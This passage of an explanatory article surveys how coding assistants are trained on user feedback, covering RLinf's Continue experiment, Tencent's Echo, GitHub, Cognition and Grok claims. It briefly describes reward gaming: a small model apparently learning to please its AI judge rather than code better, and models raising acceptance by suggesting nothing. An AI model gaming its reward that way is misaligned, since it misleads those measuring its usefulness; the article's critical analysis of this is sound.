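RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (October 2025) describes an open version of Tab's training. The developers of RLinf, a software framework for reinforcement learning, modified the open-source coding assistant Continue to report whether the user accepted each suggestion within ten seconds. Each request gets only one suggestion and one reaction, so they couldn't compare several attempts at the same request, and used a method that limits how much each update can change the model.

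There weren't enough users for a real test, so a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored each suggestion from 0 to 10 instead. Training on 3,000 Python examples raised the average score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 4.53 to 6.90 on 1,000 other examples. A model from the same family with 32 billion parameters scored only 6.55. Because the same kind of score served as both reward and test, the small model is more likely to have learned what DeepSeek-V3.1 scores highly than to have become the better programmer. The experiment shows that the training code works but provides no evidence about real users.

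### Other companies that learn from use

Tencent, the Chinese internet company, has described a slower method in much more detail than Cursor has described its own. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes training Tencent's code completion model on what programmers finally wrote. The system saves the text before and after the cursor at each request. When the user moves on, the text now between those two passages becomes the label. A larger language model trims it to the length of a useful suggestion, and the completion model learns to produce it.

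Training on the finished code avoids the need for on-policy data, because that code is a usable label for any version of the model, just as a click is for a ranking model. A rejection shows only that one suggestion was wrong. The main experiments used a fixed set of 50,000 examples, less than 2% of the 2.7 million requests that the tool's users made in a day.

Over five months the acceptance rate inside Tencent's cloud division rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, but the share of code that the model wrote rose only from 35.2% to 38.3%. As with Tab, part of the training taught the model when to suggest nothing, which can raise acceptance without producing more useful code. Dong and colleagues also improved how they extracted and filtered the data during those months, so the gain doesn't show how much fresh feedback helped. They acknowledge that the final code may be a temporary workaround, which the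 model would then learn as the right answer.

Many other companies use data from live use in ways easily confused with live updates. GitHub (2024) offered organisations their own versions of Copilot, optionally trained on their developers' prompts and Copilot's responses. Tessl's *GitHub to use Copilot interaction data for training by default* reports a change, due to take effect on April 24, 2026, to what data GitHub may train on, not to how often it updates a model. Cognition, which makes the coding tool Windsurf, says that feedback from real users directly drives its training runs. In its example, engineers noticed that the agent lacked certain search tools, built them and trained the model again.

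No company other than Cursor appears to have published details of training a model that writes text or code on users' reactions within hours of receiving them. The closest documented case is probably Kuaishou's daily fine-tuning of OneReason, a model that recommends items.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) tested the idea on a small scale, training models with 8 billion parameters on a stored batch of feedback and then on reactions to their own new answers. Every method improved in both rounds, but a program simulated the users, and Composer could go through far more than two rounds in a day.

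Elon Musk has made the broadest claim. On February 17, 2026, he announced a model capable of "rapid learning", with weekly improvements based on use and feedback, according to Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), a post on a retailer's blog. The post describes no reward, training method or test. Weekly improvements could come from new weights, new instructions to the model or repairs to the software around it, so the announcement is marketing, not evidence that users' reactions changed Grok's weights.
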